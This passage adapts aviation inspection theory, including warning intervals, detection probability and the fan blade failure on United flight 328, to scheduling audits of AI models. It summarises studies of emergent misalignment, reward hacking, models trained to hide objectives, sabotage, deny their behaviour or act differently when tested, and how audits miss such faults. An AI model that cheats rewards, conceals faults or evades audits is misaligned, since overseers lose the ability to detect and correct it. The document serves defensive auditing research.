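Variation in warning time hardly matters when inspections are 28 days apart, but it matters a great deal at short intervals, because 13% of the varying warnings last less than a day. An operator who inspected at intervals of half the average warning time would still miss about a fifth of the faults. To miss only 1%, the operator would have to inspect every 3.4 hours. This is why NAVAIR uses the shortest warning interval and gives up on this type of inspection when it can't find a lower limit.

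### When looking for signs is worth the price

Suppose the invented assistant's faults now develop slowly. A fault still starts every 200 nights on average, but it shows signs for an average of seven days before causing an obvious failure. An audit still costs $20,000.

If the operator has not audited for a long time, the chance that a fault is in its warning period on the day of the audit is about 7/200, or 3.5%. With more frequent audits, the chance is even smaller for each one, because the previous audit has already removed some of the faults. An audit can therefore pay for itself only if preventing a failure saves more than $20,000/0.035, or about $571,000. Below that amount, no schedule of such audits is worthwhile, and the operator should let the failure happen and repair it, unless it would endanger people.

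If a failure costs $2 million more than an early repair, the cheapest schedule is to audit about once a week. Audits and failures together then cost about $6,500 a day, compared with $10,000 without audits. Even on this schedule, well over a third of the faults cause a failure before an audit finds them.

Berrade, Calvo and Badía (2023), in *Maintenance of systems with critical components*, reach a similar conclusion with a more detailed model. Their example is the part that keeps a car engine's timing belt tight. If it fails, the belt goes slack, the pistons hit the valves and the engine is ruined. A mechanic can spot the defect before the part fails, but they find that inspections save money only if the engine can run long enough with the defect. Whether inspections save money also depends on their quality and on the share of engines with a weak part.

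### Too many slow failures in the records

An operator needs a good estimate of the warning time. Its own inspection records are misleading because they overrepresent faults that develop slowly, which are more likely than fast ones to be present on the day of an inspection.

Suppose half of a model's faults give two days of warning, the other half give 60 days, and audits take place every 28 days. The audits find all the slow faults but only one in 14 of the fast ones. About 93% of the faults in the audit records are therefore slow, and an operator who read only those records would conclude that fast faults are rare.

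Redmond shows that breakdown records have the opposite bias. Every fault that caused a breakdown between two perfect inspections must have had a warning time shorter than the inspection interval. If warning times are exponential with a true average of seven days and audits take place every 28 days, the average warning time is 13.5 days for faults found by audits and 4.9 days for faults that cause failures.

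If the operator used the 13.5-day figure uncorrected and audited at half that interval, 36% of faults would still cause a failure before an audit found them. To avoid this error, the operator can combine both kinds of record and correct statistically for how each fault was discovered. Redmond does this by choosing the distribution of warning times that makes all the observations together most likely.

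Maintenance researchers have often had to ask engineers how long ago a fault probably started and how much longer the part would have lasted. The operator of an AI model can answer the first question much more precisely by searching the model's nightly checkpoints for the first sign of the fault.

This correction works only if the records include some faults of each kind. If a model's most dangerous failures develop within hours and cause damage without anyone noticing, neither the audit records nor the breakdown records will contain their warning times.

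### How abruptly models start to misbehave

Fine-tuning experiments give some idea of how fast an AI failure can develop. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, although its training data contained no such answers. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) examined when the change occurs during training. They repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models, using 5,400 code examples in about 40 training steps, with the weights adjusted once per step, after 128 examples. For comparison, they trained a second copy of each model on secure code, then asked both copies to complete sentences, including one about betrayal by a trusted person. A DeepSeek model trained on secure code wrote that it would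 "end the friendship", while the copy trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun.

Of the 12 open models, only two became misaligned in both of their training runs, which had different random starting conditions, and three others became misaligned in one. For each of the seven affected runs, Schreiber and Goldstein identified the last saved version that was not measurably worse than its secure counterpart. These versions came from steps 8, 8, 12, 24, 28, 32 and 36. In one DeepSeek run, behaviour stayed almost normal until step 8, after about 1,000 examples, and then worsened sharply.

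This timing is inconsistent by the standards of machine maintenance. The same Qwen model, trained on the same data, stayed sound until step 24 in one run but only until step 12 in the other. An engineer following NAVAIR's rule would plan for 8 steps, the shortest time observed.

The models learned to write insecure code before they became broadly malicious, which gave a kind of warning. On average, they had acquired 93% of that skill by the last training step before they became malicious, so a test of their code would have revealed the problem first. But this order did not hold when Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice. All 12 became misaligned, on average after less than 40% of the training, and stopping early enough to avoid it always meant losing more than a tenth of the skill. Reckless medical advice is close to the harmful behaviour that the sentences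 were used to test for, so the warning sign and the failure appeared almost together.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that the rate of misaligned answers from a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, jumped as soon as training on risky financial advice began. They alternated this with training on sound advice, using 6,000 questions that each had a good and a bad answer. During training, they repeatedly asked the model eight harmless questions, 50 times each, and had another model grade the answers.

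Some of this abruptness may come from how researchers measure it. Rao and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned only if the grader scored it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. A fall in the alignment score from 90 to 35 would not have counted, so a gradual decline could look like a sudden jump. This gives operators a reason to record the scores as well as the number of failures.

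At first, about 40 examples of sound advice seemed to cure the model, and it stayed well behaved when the risky advice returned. But the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the model could be misaligned again. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, had also found that about 120 examples of secure code almost completely suppressed misalignment in GPT-4o. Given Rao and colleagues' result, an operator should test such a repair carefully before relying on it instead of a rollback.

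Most of these experiments trained on entirely harmful data, unlike an ordinary nightly update. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. A few bad examples in a large dataset would therefore probably not cause this particular failure. A faulty reward is more worrying because it can affect every example at once, as it did in Composer's training.

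### Training that rewards cheating

A model can also learn to cheat when training rewards a result that is easy to measure instead of the one people want. Researchers call this reward hacking. For example, a program can pass its tests without solving the problem they are meant to check.

Khalifa and Khan (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, built a training environment that records separately whether a model passes the tests and whether its mathematics is correct, so they could measure cheating exactly. They fine-tuned open models on worked examples, then trained them further with rewards. When as little as 1% of the examples contained cheating, the models learned to cheat, and the cheating resurfaced during the reward training. That training strengthened the cheating and spread it to tasks outside the original environment.

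Here the fault began in one stage of training and did most of its harm in a later one. That leaves time for an inspection in between, if the inspectors know what to look for and can detect a weak habit. The early start also complicates rollback, because an operator who discovered the cheating late and returned to the version from just before the reward training would restore a model that had already learned to cheat.

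In a related experiment, Wang and colleagues used rewards to train OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, to give incorrect answers, and its misalignment increased gradually during training. Separately, they tested a model that had learned to cheat on real programming tasks. It scored 0% on their main test of misalignment, so an audit that used only that test would have passed it, but it showed more deception and more sabotage of oversight in other tests.

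### Signs inside the model

A mechanic who looks under the car sees the rust before the driver hears anything. Similarly, someone with access to a language model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, may be able to detect a change before it affects the answers.

Wang and colleagues used a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to break GPT-4o's activations down into about 2.1 million features, each of which responds to a particular kind of text. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", responded strongly to speech by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and suppressing it in the misaligned models reduced such answers. The feature therefore appears to help cause the misalignment.

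They then trained models on mixtures with different shares of bad data. The feature became clearly more active when only 5% of the data was bad, while behavioural tests still found no misalignment. It was also more active in the model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and passed the main test.

This is the most direct evidence of an early sign, but it does not establish a warning time. The study compared separately trained models with different data, and nobody followed one model from the first sign to the failure. Suppose the share of bad health advice in the assistant's data rose from zero by one percentage point a night. If the effects carried over directly, the sign would appear in the feature by night 5 and the model would misbehave by night 25, which could leave up to 20 nights to act. If the share jumped from zero to 25% in one night, there would be no warning time.

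Persona vectors, also introduced in 2025, are a simpler tool for the same purpose. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that researchers can start from a written description of a trait, such as a tendency to flatter, and automatically find the corresponding direction in the activations. An operator can then measure how far the model moves in that direction. The same method can flag training examples likely to push the model towards the trait, including some that ordinary content filters miss. Checking the data this way gives a warning before the update begins.

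Later work supports the idea that a small part of the activations is responsible for the misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that removing a small set of directions from a model's activations throughout a harmful fine-tune cut the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero across 2,100 answers. Adding the same directions to the untouched model produced misalignment. If the failure depends on these directions, it makes sense to monitor them, but the experiment tested prevention and did not measure whether they change before behaviour does.

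Another proposed warning sign is less well supported. Turner and colleagues reported in 2025 that models learned misalignment within a narrow window of training steps, as the weights added by fine-tuning abruptly changed direction. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) treats such transitions as established. It predicts that behaviour changes some time after the size of the training adjustments peaks, which would give operators a warning. The formula for the delay still lacks rigorous bounds for this kind of training.

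Rao and colleagues largely failed to reproduce the internal signal. They saw a sudden change of direction around step 200 of the first harmful phase, but it did not match the rise in misaligned answers. In later phases, the measure rose and fell repeatedly whether the model was getting better or worse. The size of the adjustments also had no clear peak, apart from one near step 200 that the researchers considered spurious. They tested one model on mainly one type of data, so the signal may still work elsewhere, but an operator could not safely base an audit schedule on it.

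The toxic persona feature has stronger support, though Wang and colleagues point out that their task was fairly easy. They already knew what misbehaviour to look for, it was simple to provoke, and the fine-tuning was short. They found the important features among the 100 that rose most on the training data, without using the misalignment tests to search for them, but someone would still have to recognise which of those 100 were dangerous. In Kaplan's Qwen model, behaviour with reasoning switched off shifted long before the normal answers did. This early sign takes less work to check because an auditor can observe it without examining the activations.

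### A failure that fits into one update

In all seven of Schreiber and Goldstein's affected runs, the model went from sound to misaligned within 5,400 examples. A nightly update could easily contain that many. Users could then have a sound model on Monday, perhaps with no sign of trouble, and a harmful one on Tuesday. The fault might have developed gradually during the night's training, but no user or auditor would have seen the versions in between.

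When an overnight update causes the failure, the warning interval (PF) is zero days of service, so the formula for the audit interval, I = PF/n, has no useful solution. Auditing Monday's version more thoroughly would not help if the cause lies in Monday night's data, and auditing Tuesday's version after release can only shorten the harm. To catch the failure in time, the operator has to check each new version before release. The check doesn't stop a version from going wrong, but a version that fails it can be withheld before it harms anyone.

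Testing saved versions during training can also let the operator release the last sound one instead of discarding the whole night's update. If misalignment can begin after 8 steps, as in the DeepSeek runs, the half-interval rule means testing every 4 steps. Slower training may also help. When Schreiber and Goldstein reduced the size of GPT-4o's training adjustments to 3% of the default, the model kept almost 98% of its new skill, and the misalignment shrank by about three quarters.

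At the illustrative $20,000 per audit, checking every nightly version would cost too much, so the operator would need a much cheaper check or less frequent releases. Suppose the operator combines 28 nights of training into one release and audits it before users get it. If the audit misses nothing, this costs about $714 a day and users never meet a harmful update. Auditing the live assistant every 28 days costs $1,414 a day, about half of it in harm. But holding back updates makes users wait an average of 14 days longer for each night's improvements, so it is cheaper only if that delay costs less than $700 a day.

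A check before release can still miss a slow change if it compares each version only with the previous one. Suppose the share of requests in which a coding model makes an edit falls by 0.5% of its current value every night. Each version looks almost the same as the one before it, but after 28 nights the share has fallen by 13%. The operator would notice the decline sooner by comparing every version with a fixed reference, such as the last version that passed a full audit.

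Drift can also come from the outside world, as it did for the neural network of Vela and colleagues that worked well for a year before it began to fail. The warning interval for this kind of drift can be weeks or months of ordinary service, and the operator can still use it to set the time between audits.

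## Inspections that miss the fault

A check before release protects users only if it finds the fault. Most of the schedules so far are based on perfect inspections, but inspectors overlook cracks, and in trials with deliberately flawed AI models, auditors have often failed to find the flaw. The probability of detection is the chance that one inspection finds a fault that is present. When this probability is low, the operator has to audit more often or audit differently, and the right choice depends on why the audits miss faults.

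### Measuring the probability of detection

To measure it for cracks in metal, engineers collect specimens with cracks of known size, have inspectors examine them, and record each crack as a hit or a miss. Inspectors miss most tiny cracks and find most large ones, so engineers fit a rising curve to the results. A common choice is

p/(1 − p) = (a/a₅₀)^b

where p is the probability of detecting a crack of length a, a₅₀ is the length that inspectors find half the time, and b sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose inspectors find half of all 1 mm cracks and 90% of 2 mm cracks. Then b is about 3.2, and the curve gives 99% at 4 mm but only 10% at 0.5 mm.

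The US Department of Defense's *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (2009) is the usual guide to these trials. According to the handbook pages of AFGROW, a crack-growth program, the US Air Force and many others prefer to estimate the whole curve, while NASA tests its suppliers on cracks of a single size. An inspector who finds all 29 of 29 cracks of that size has shown, with 95% confidence, a probability of detection of at least 90%, because anyone below 90% would find all 29 less than 5% of the time. Estimating the full curve takes more specimens, and a common rule of thumb is at least 60.

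Engineers call the crack size that meets the 90% standard "a90/95" and often treat it as the smallest crack they can rely on finding. But inspectors may still miss one in ten cracks of that size. Iowa State University's *Reliably Detected Flaw Size* points out that one inspection may reduce the risk only tenfold, while the target is no more than one catastrophe in a billion flight hours. Estimates of a90/95 also vary widely from one trial to the next. Engineers can't tell from the curve alone how many large cracks an inspection has missed, since that also depends on how many there were to begin with.

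For an AI model, the nearest equivalent of crack length is probably how often the bad behaviour occurs. If it occurs in a share q of conversations like the auditors' own, it will appear at least once in N test conversations with probability 1 − (1 − q)^N. With 300 conversations, that probability is 95% for a behaviour that occurs once in 100 conversations and 3% for one that occurs once in 10,000. The auditors must also recognise the behaviour. A single detection figure for an audit therefore means little without a description of the fault.

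### How many inspections are enough

NAVAIR's manual also has a formula for choosing n, the number of inspections within the warning interval. If each inspection detects the fault with probability d, the fault escapes all n inspections with probability (1 − d)^n. Setting this equal to the highest acceptable miss probability P gives

n = ln P / ln(1 − d)

To achieve a P of 0.001, the operator has to inspect 3 times within the warning interval if d = 0.9, and about 14 times if d = 0.4. If the assistant's faults gave seven days of warning, the operator would need an audit every 56 hours in the first case and every 12 hours in the second. At the illustrative $20,000 each, the audits would cost about $8,600 a day in the first case and $40,000 a day in the second.

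NAVAIR describes this formula as conservative because it assumes that a fault is always present. The formula also uses the same d for every inspection, although a crack becomes easier to find as it grows. On the curve above, a crack that measures 0.5 mm, 1 mm and 2 mm at three successive inspections has a 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 4.5%, chance of being missed all three times.

When a failure would cost only money, a poor inspection may not be worth doing. Without audits, the assistant's earlier failures, which each cost $2 million more than an early repair, come to an average of $10,000 a day. If every fault now gives exactly seven days of warning, a weekly audit that costs $2,857 a day has to catch at least 29% of faults to pay for itself. Auditing more often won't make a worse audit worth its cost, because each extra audit costs the same and catches fewer additional faults than the one before.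 *A Criterion for the Economic Application of Imperfect Inspections* develops a more general test of this kind.

Maintenance records rarely show whether inspections missed a fault because they overlooked its signs or because the signs appeared too late. NAVAIR's formulas for estimating the warning interval from past results need a value for d, the probability that an inspection detects a fault that is already showing signs. If inspections every ten days catch 80% of faults before they cause a failure, the estimated warning interval is about 32 days when d is 0.4 and about 9 days when d is 0.9.

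If a fault gives no warning and does steady harm, each miss extends the harm by a full interval. The average delay before discovery rises from T/2 to T(1/d − 1/2), where T is the time between audits. The least costly interval is then

T = √(2dc / ((2 − d)kr))

where c is the price of an audit, k the daily harm and r the failure rate, in line with Kaio and Osaki's result for imperfect inspections. For the nightly assistant, the best interval falls from 28 days to 26 if d is 0.9, and to 14 if d is 0.4. In the second case the total daily cost doubles, to $2,828.

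Imperfect audits also make rollback less reliable. If d is 0.4, then 60% of the faults that an audit finds were missed by at least one earlier audit. In those cases, restoring the version that passed the last audit would bring the fault back. The operator should first test that version for the specific fault, which is usually easier than searching for an unknown one.

### Misses with a shared cause

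All these formulas assume that each inspection has an independent chance of finding the fault. At d = 0.4, three independent audits together miss 0.6³, or 22%, of faults. But suppose audits miss 60% of faults because those faults appear only in a language that the auditors never use. Three audits still miss 60%, and so do 14, although the formula gives a miss rate below 0.1% for 14 audits.

Most cases probably lie between these extremes, because some faults are harder to find than others. If an audit has an 80% chance of detecting each fault in one half and can't detect those in the other half, the average detection chance is again 40%, and three audits miss just over half of all faults. An operator who knows only the average can't tell which case applies, but can find out by auditing the same known faults repeatedly and checking whether the audits keep missing the same ones.

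### The fan blade on flight 328

On 20 February 2021, a fan blade broke off in the right engine of United Airlines flight 328, a Boeing 777, about five minutes after takeoff from Denver. The engine caught fire, and large pieces of its casing fell on a park and a residential area. The crew landed safely, and no one was injured. According to the 2023 *Aviation Investigation Final Report* by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the blade broke because of a fatigue crack that had started in one of its internal cavities.

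Pratt & Whitney, the engine's maker, looked for such cracks with thermal acoustic imaging. Inspectors paint the blade, vibrate it and watch it with a thermal camera, which detects the heat produced when the two sides of a crack rub together. The blades from flight 328 went through this inspection in 2014 and 2016. In 2016 the software marked two faint indications very close to where the crack began, and the inspector attributed them to camera noise or loose grit. The procedure called for a second scan or a team review, but investigators found no record of either.

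In February 2018 a blade of the same type broke on another United 777, and reviewers looked again at the 2016 images. They accepted the first inspector's interpretation, and the blade in those images stayed in service. The review did lead Pratt & Whitney to remove about 300 of 9,600 blades after checking their records, according to Aviation Week's *Fan Blade Fatigue Evidence In United 777 Engine Failure*. But looking at the same images again was far from an independent inspection of the blade that stayed in service.

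The blade that broke in 2018 had a similar history. The NTSB (2021) found that scans in both 2010 and 2015 had recorded a thermal indication. Aviation Week reports that the agency traced that failure to Pratt & Whitney's insufficient training for the inspection process. Poor training can lead several inspectors to dismiss the same kind of mark, so more inspections of the same type would help less than the formula predicts.

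The interval was also too long. After the 2018 failure, Pratt & Whitney recommended a thermal inspection at least every 6,500 cycles (a cycle is roughly one flight), and the FAA made this mandatory in March 2019. The blade on flight 328 broke 2,979 cycles after its last inspection. Investigators estimated from marks on the broken surface that the crack had grown steadily for about 3,150 cycles. If that was roughly the warning interval, inspections 6,500 cycles apart would have caught only about half of such cracks in time, even if they detected every crack present. The NTSB named both the inadequate inspection and the infrequent schedule as contributing causes.

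After the accident, the whole fleet had to pass a thermal inspection before flying again. The thermal interval then dropped to 1,000 cycles, and Pratt & Whitney added an ultrasonic test every 275 cycles. About 3 thermal and 11 ultrasonic inspections now fit into 3,150 cycles. The ultrasonic test can find smaller cracks and doesn't depend on an inspector's reading of a faint warm spot, so it should share fewer causes of error with the thermal method.

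### Faults outside the test's reach

Test coverage is the share of failure types that a test can detect. Repeating a test can catch a fault that it missed by chance, but won't detect failure types that the test doesn't cover.

Suppose the assistant's filter fails once in 200 days on average, and its 28-day tests detect only 80% of failure types. The other 20% are found only in a yearly review by outside experts. Applying the unavailability formula to each group, with its own failure rate and test interval, shows that the types the tests detect disable the filter about 5% of the time and the types they miss about 16%. Allowing for overlap, the filter is out of action about 21% of the time. The table shows what the operator gains from each change.

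| Change | Share of time without protection |
|---|---|
| None | 21% |
| Test every 14 days | 19% |
| Test every day | 16% |
| Hold the expert review every six months | 14% |
| Raise the tests' coverage from 80% to 90% | 14% |

Even daily testing helps less than moderately better coverage. If the tests could detect every type of failure but missed each failure 20% of the time by chance, the filter would be down only about 10% of the time on the original schedule. Both kinds of test find 80% of failures on the first attempt, so an operator who measured only that figure could not tell which kind it had.

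The same calculation applies to harmful changes in the assistant itself. At the illustrative $10,000 a day, the types of change that audits can't detect would cost about $1,600 a day, no matter how often the operator ran those audits.

An operator can't measure coverage directly, since nobody has a full list of the ways a model can fail. It can take faults that came to light by other means, such as user complaints, and count how many the tests would have caught. It can also draw tests from real use, because scenarios that an auditor invents can be contrived or inconsistent and may leave out the situations in which users meet the fault. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes audits that start from public records of real coding sessions, which an auditing model then continues over several turns.

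### False alarms and the first interval

Inspectors can find more faults by acting on fainter signals, but they will also reject more sound parts. The standards body ASTM (2021) uses the term "decision threshold" for the level above which a signal counts as a find and below which it counts as a miss. In 2016, a lower threshold might have led inspectors to reject the blade from flight 328, along with other blades that contained nothing more serious than grit.

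The ultrasonic tests after the accident flagged possible cracks in 102 blades. Pratt & Whitney cut up 15 of them and confirmed cracks in nine. It had chosen the blades that looked most likely to be cracked, so the share with cracks among the other 87 is probably lower. An airline can accept scrapping a few sound blades to avoid another engine fire. For the assistant, a false alarm could cause an unnecessary rollback that discards weeks of useful training.

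Suppose an audit detects 90% of harmful changes but also raises a false alarm on 10% of sound versions. With audits every 28 days, a harmful change is present at about 13% of them, and about 58% of alarms are correct. With nightly audits, a harmful change is present at only about 0.5% of them, so just 4% of alarms are correct and the operator gets about 36 false ones a year. People who receive that many may start to dismiss them, so the operator needs a second, different test to confirm an alarm before acting on it.

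Kaio and Osaki studied inspections that can miss a failure or raise a false alarm, on a machine with a constant failure rate. They proved that the first interval should be longer than the later ones, which should all be equal. The owner knows that the machine works at the start, but after a clean inspection knows only that it probably works, because the inspection may have missed a failure, so it makes sense to inspect again sooner.

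In one of their examples, the machine lasts 50 days on average (taking their time unit as a day), inspections miss 10% of failures, and there are no false alarms. The best schedule is to inspect first after 15.1 days and then every 13.4 days. Their figures for cases with false alarms are less convincing, because the expected cost drops from 77 to 14 when the false-alarm rate rises from zero to 10%, even though each false alarm ends a working machine's service early.

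The difference between the first interval and later ones grows when inspections are poor. For the nightly assistant with d = 0.4 and no false alarms, the first audit under the same model falls on about day 35 and later ones follow every 13 days. The first audit would probably miss a fault that was present, so the schedule relies on the closely spaced audits that follow. But the long first interval is justified only if the operator is sure the assistant was sound at launch. If the only evidence is a launch audit with the same 40% detection rate, the operator should use the shorter interval from the beginning. The same is true if new training methods carry extra risk early on.

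### How often AI audits succeed

Researchers measure how well AI audits detect flaws by planting one in a model and asking auditors to find it. In a 2025 exercise, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers, and not to reveal this objective. Four teams looked for the objective without being told what it was, and three found it. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. The nightly assistant's operator has such data, but a customer who rents a model usually doesn't.

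Anthropic then gave the same problem to an AI agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and examine its internal workings. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that the agent succeeded in 13% of attempts, and that the rate rose to 42% when many agents worked in parallel and another process combined their findings. Four agents would have reached that rate if their attempts had been independent and the combining step perfect. The gain may have been smaller partly because the agents tended to fixate on their early hypotheses. A second type of agent, which held hundreds of conversations with each model, found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but people had to read the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

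A larger trial, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), planted 14 behaviours in 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B. Some versions flattered every user, while others subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions. An auditing agent examined each version 16 times with each set of tools. It could name up to ten suspected behaviours each time, and it succeeded if any of them was right. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which had a second model write many varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. On the versions hardest to audit, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%.

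These averages hide large differences between faults. Using chat alone, the agent found a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but it found a habit of agreeing with users' mistakes in only 17. The average detection rate for these two behaviours is 60%, so three independent audits should miss about 6% of faults. Calculating the miss rate for each behaviour separately and then averaging the two gives 20%, almost all of it from the second behaviour.

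Changing the audit method can help more than repeating the same audit. When the agent also received transcripts from Petri, an automated tool for testing models in long conversations, it found the agreeable habit in 41 of 64 runs, but the concern for animal welfare in only 37. If runs are independent for any given behaviour, two audits by chat alone would miss these behaviours 27% of the time on average, compared with 15% for one audit by chat and one with Petri.

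More tools did not always help. One technique meant to make the models more honest often made them admit to faults they did not have. The agent followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, so a stronger model may do better.

Human judgment made a large difference in a trial of Anthropic's pre-release procedure. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. A researcher working with an automated agent identified all five correctly within two hours, but the agent's summary and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had nearly always flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, but it lost this evidence when summarising about 2,100 of them. As with the fan blade,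 the inspection failed at interpreting a sign it had recorded.

Three successes out of three are also weak evidence. By the reasoning behind the 29-crack test, they are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true detection rate as low as 37%. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide their behaviour from an audit.

An AI auditor added to a human audit is not necessarily an independent check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that people and AI agents may overlook the same systematic errors in safety research and become confident in a false result. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which would make misses correlated across every audit they can recognise.

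### Planted flaws and natural ones

Researchers plant flaws so that they know the right answer. With natural misbehaviour, the truth is often unknown, as *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) notes, so nobody can count the misses. Crack trials have the same problem. NASA reviewed its detection trials from the 1970s and found that the detection limits were too optimistic because of how engineers had made the artificial flaws, the sizes they had chosen and the simple statistics they had used.

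Trials of AI audits could overstate or understate how often audits find real faults. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training on one behaviour may leave clear traces inside a model, making it easier to audit than one whose bad behaviour emerged more diffusely. With the best tool, their auditing agent found 83 to 87% of behaviours that a model had learned from documents describing them, but it gained much less from that tool when the model had learned from examples. On the other hand, they trained their models to deny the behaviour, whereas a model that develops a fault by accident in nightly training may not hide it.

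One alternative is to look for behaviour that has already occurred in real use. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) describes using automated audits to try to reproduce the four steps of a real incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI platform Hugging Face. Success rates varied greatly between the steps, and the hardest needed far more attempts. Unlike an auditor of a new model, the researchers knew exactly what they were looking for.

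The success rates are therefore best used to compare methods. An operator that used 58% as d in NAVAIR's formula would be assuming that its model's faults resemble the 14 in the trial. It would get a better estimate by planting several kinds of flaw in copies of its own model and measuring what share of each kind its auditors find. The rate for the hardest kind could then serve as a cautious value of d.

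### Repairs that weaken the test

When an audit finds a fault, the operator may prefer to train it away rather than roll the model back and lose useful updates. The obvious training data are the conversations in which the model failed. But the model can learn to behave well in those conversations and others like them while keeping the fault elsewhere, so passing the same audit again would not show that the repair had worked.

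Suppose the operator thinks a cure and a superficial repair are equally likely. The model passes the old audit in both cases, so the chance of a cure is still 50% after a pass. If the model passes a new audit that would find the remaining fault 80% of the time, the chance of a cure rises to 83%.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues deliberately trained models not to confess their behaviours. At first, models that had learned their behaviour from documents confessed it in response to about 51% of test prompts. The researchers collected conversations in which models confessed, rewrote the answers to remove the confession and trained the models on the edited conversations. Confessions became far rarer, but the behaviour remained. The training also included examples of the behaviour to preserve it, so an ordinary repair would not necessarily end this way. Still, the experiment shows that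 training can remove the evidence an auditor relies on and leave the fault in place.

The risk grows if the operator repeats the cycle. Each round removes faults that the audit can detect, so the faults it misses make up a growing share of those that remain. A record of clean audits therefore becomes weaker evidence that the model is free of faults. Rollback avoids this because the operator restores old weights without training on the audit's findings.

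If the operator does retrain, it should keep some tests out of the training data and use them only to check the repair. Another approach, described in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), is to tell an auditing model which behaviour to provoke and have it invent a fresh scenario each time. In that study, the same Claude model ran and judged the conversations, so a blind spot in that model could affect both steps. If auditors test the live version of an assistant that learns from its users, the test conversations may enter that night's training data, and the operator has to filter them out to keep the audit useful.

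## How aviation sets and revises its intervals

An operator can estimate how many faults its audits miss by planting flaws in copies of its model, but it must also choose a first audit interval when the model has almost no track record. Aircraft makers have this problem with every new design, because they must publish inspection intervals before any airline has flown the aircraft. They start with short intervals and lengthen them as evidence comes in from hundreds of aircraft. Whether an AI operator can do the same depends on what it can use in place of that fleet.

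### One task, from the analysis to the hangar

Mechanics have to test a simple fire detector that does not report its own faults. The manufacturer decides how often they should test it by using MSG-3, a decision method that grew out of the airlines' planning for the Boeing 747 and rests on the same ideas as Nowlan and Heap's work. *Regulatory pathways to certifiable condition based maintenance solutions in aviation* (Meissner, Pohya and colleagues, 2025) describes the method's two steps. Analysts first sort each possible failure by its effects into one of five categories, numbered 5 to 9, and then look for a task that would deal with the failure.

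| Would the crew notice the failure in normal work? | Worst effect | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Danger | 5 |
| Yes | Disrupted flights | 6 |
| Yes | Repair costs only | 7 |
| No | Danger if something else also fails | 8 |
| No | Disruption or cost only | 9 |

The detector belongs in category 8 because its failure is dangerous only if there is also a fire. *IMPS Issue 02* (2022), the process standard that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) shares with US and other regulators, allows analysts to call a failure evident only if it becomes apparent before the next day's flying, normally within 24 hours. By that rule, a fault in the nightly assistant is a hidden failure if users start complaining about it only after three days.

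Manufacturers have a reason to understate the risk when they answer the questions about danger. According to EASA's *Meeting Notes 2025 IMRBPB Annual Meeting* (2025), from a meeting of regulators and industry, manufacturers often claim that the pilots could prevent the danger. EASA wants them to list any functions that are inhibited at the time, so that reviewers can judge the claim.

In the second step, the analysts go through a fixed list of tasks: lubrication or servicing, a pass-or-fail check, an inspection for deterioration, an overhaul, and replacement. Lubrication won't help a fire detector, but a pass-or-fail check will show whether it works. Suppose they schedule this check every 6,000 flight hours (an illustrative figure). If no task had worked, the manufacturer would have had to redesign the detector, because its failure can endanger people.

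A working group then reviews the analysis. EASA recommends that at least three airlines or maintenance companies take part, and the chair normally comes from an airline. An industry steering committee accepts the results, and the Maintenance Review Board, which consists only of regulators, approves the finished report. The FAA's *Maintenance Review Boards, Maintenance Type Boards, and Original Equipment Manufacturer/Type Certificate Holder* (2024) requires this approval before the manufacturer delivers the first aircraft.

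The manufacturer copies the task into its planning document. According to the training company Sofema Aviation Services (2019), this document combines the board's requirements with other mandatory tasks and adds the working hours and skills each one needs. Each airline then writes a maintenance programme and submits it to its own regulator. Lapesa Barrera defines this programme as the document listing the scheduled tasks and how often they are due. The airline can adapt many tasks to its operations but cannot delete those in categories 5 and 8.

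Finally, the airline has to fit the detector check into a hangar visit. Airlines have traditionally grouped tasks into letter checks: an A check every few hundred flight hours, a C check every 18 months or so, and a D check every six to ten years, in which mechanics take much of the aircraft apart. An aircraft that flies ten hours a day flies about 5,500 hours between C checks. The airline would test the detector at each C check, about 500 hours early, to avoid taking the aircraft out of service twice.

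Aviation is moving away from letter checks. EASA's *Meeting Notes 2023 IMRBPB Annual Meeting* (2023) describes working without them as the current standard and reports that the board agreed to remove them from MSG-3. Each task now has its own interval, and the airline groups tasks as it likes. An AI operator could do the same with a monthly audit and a much more frequent filter test, combining them on days when both are due.

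### First inspections and repeats

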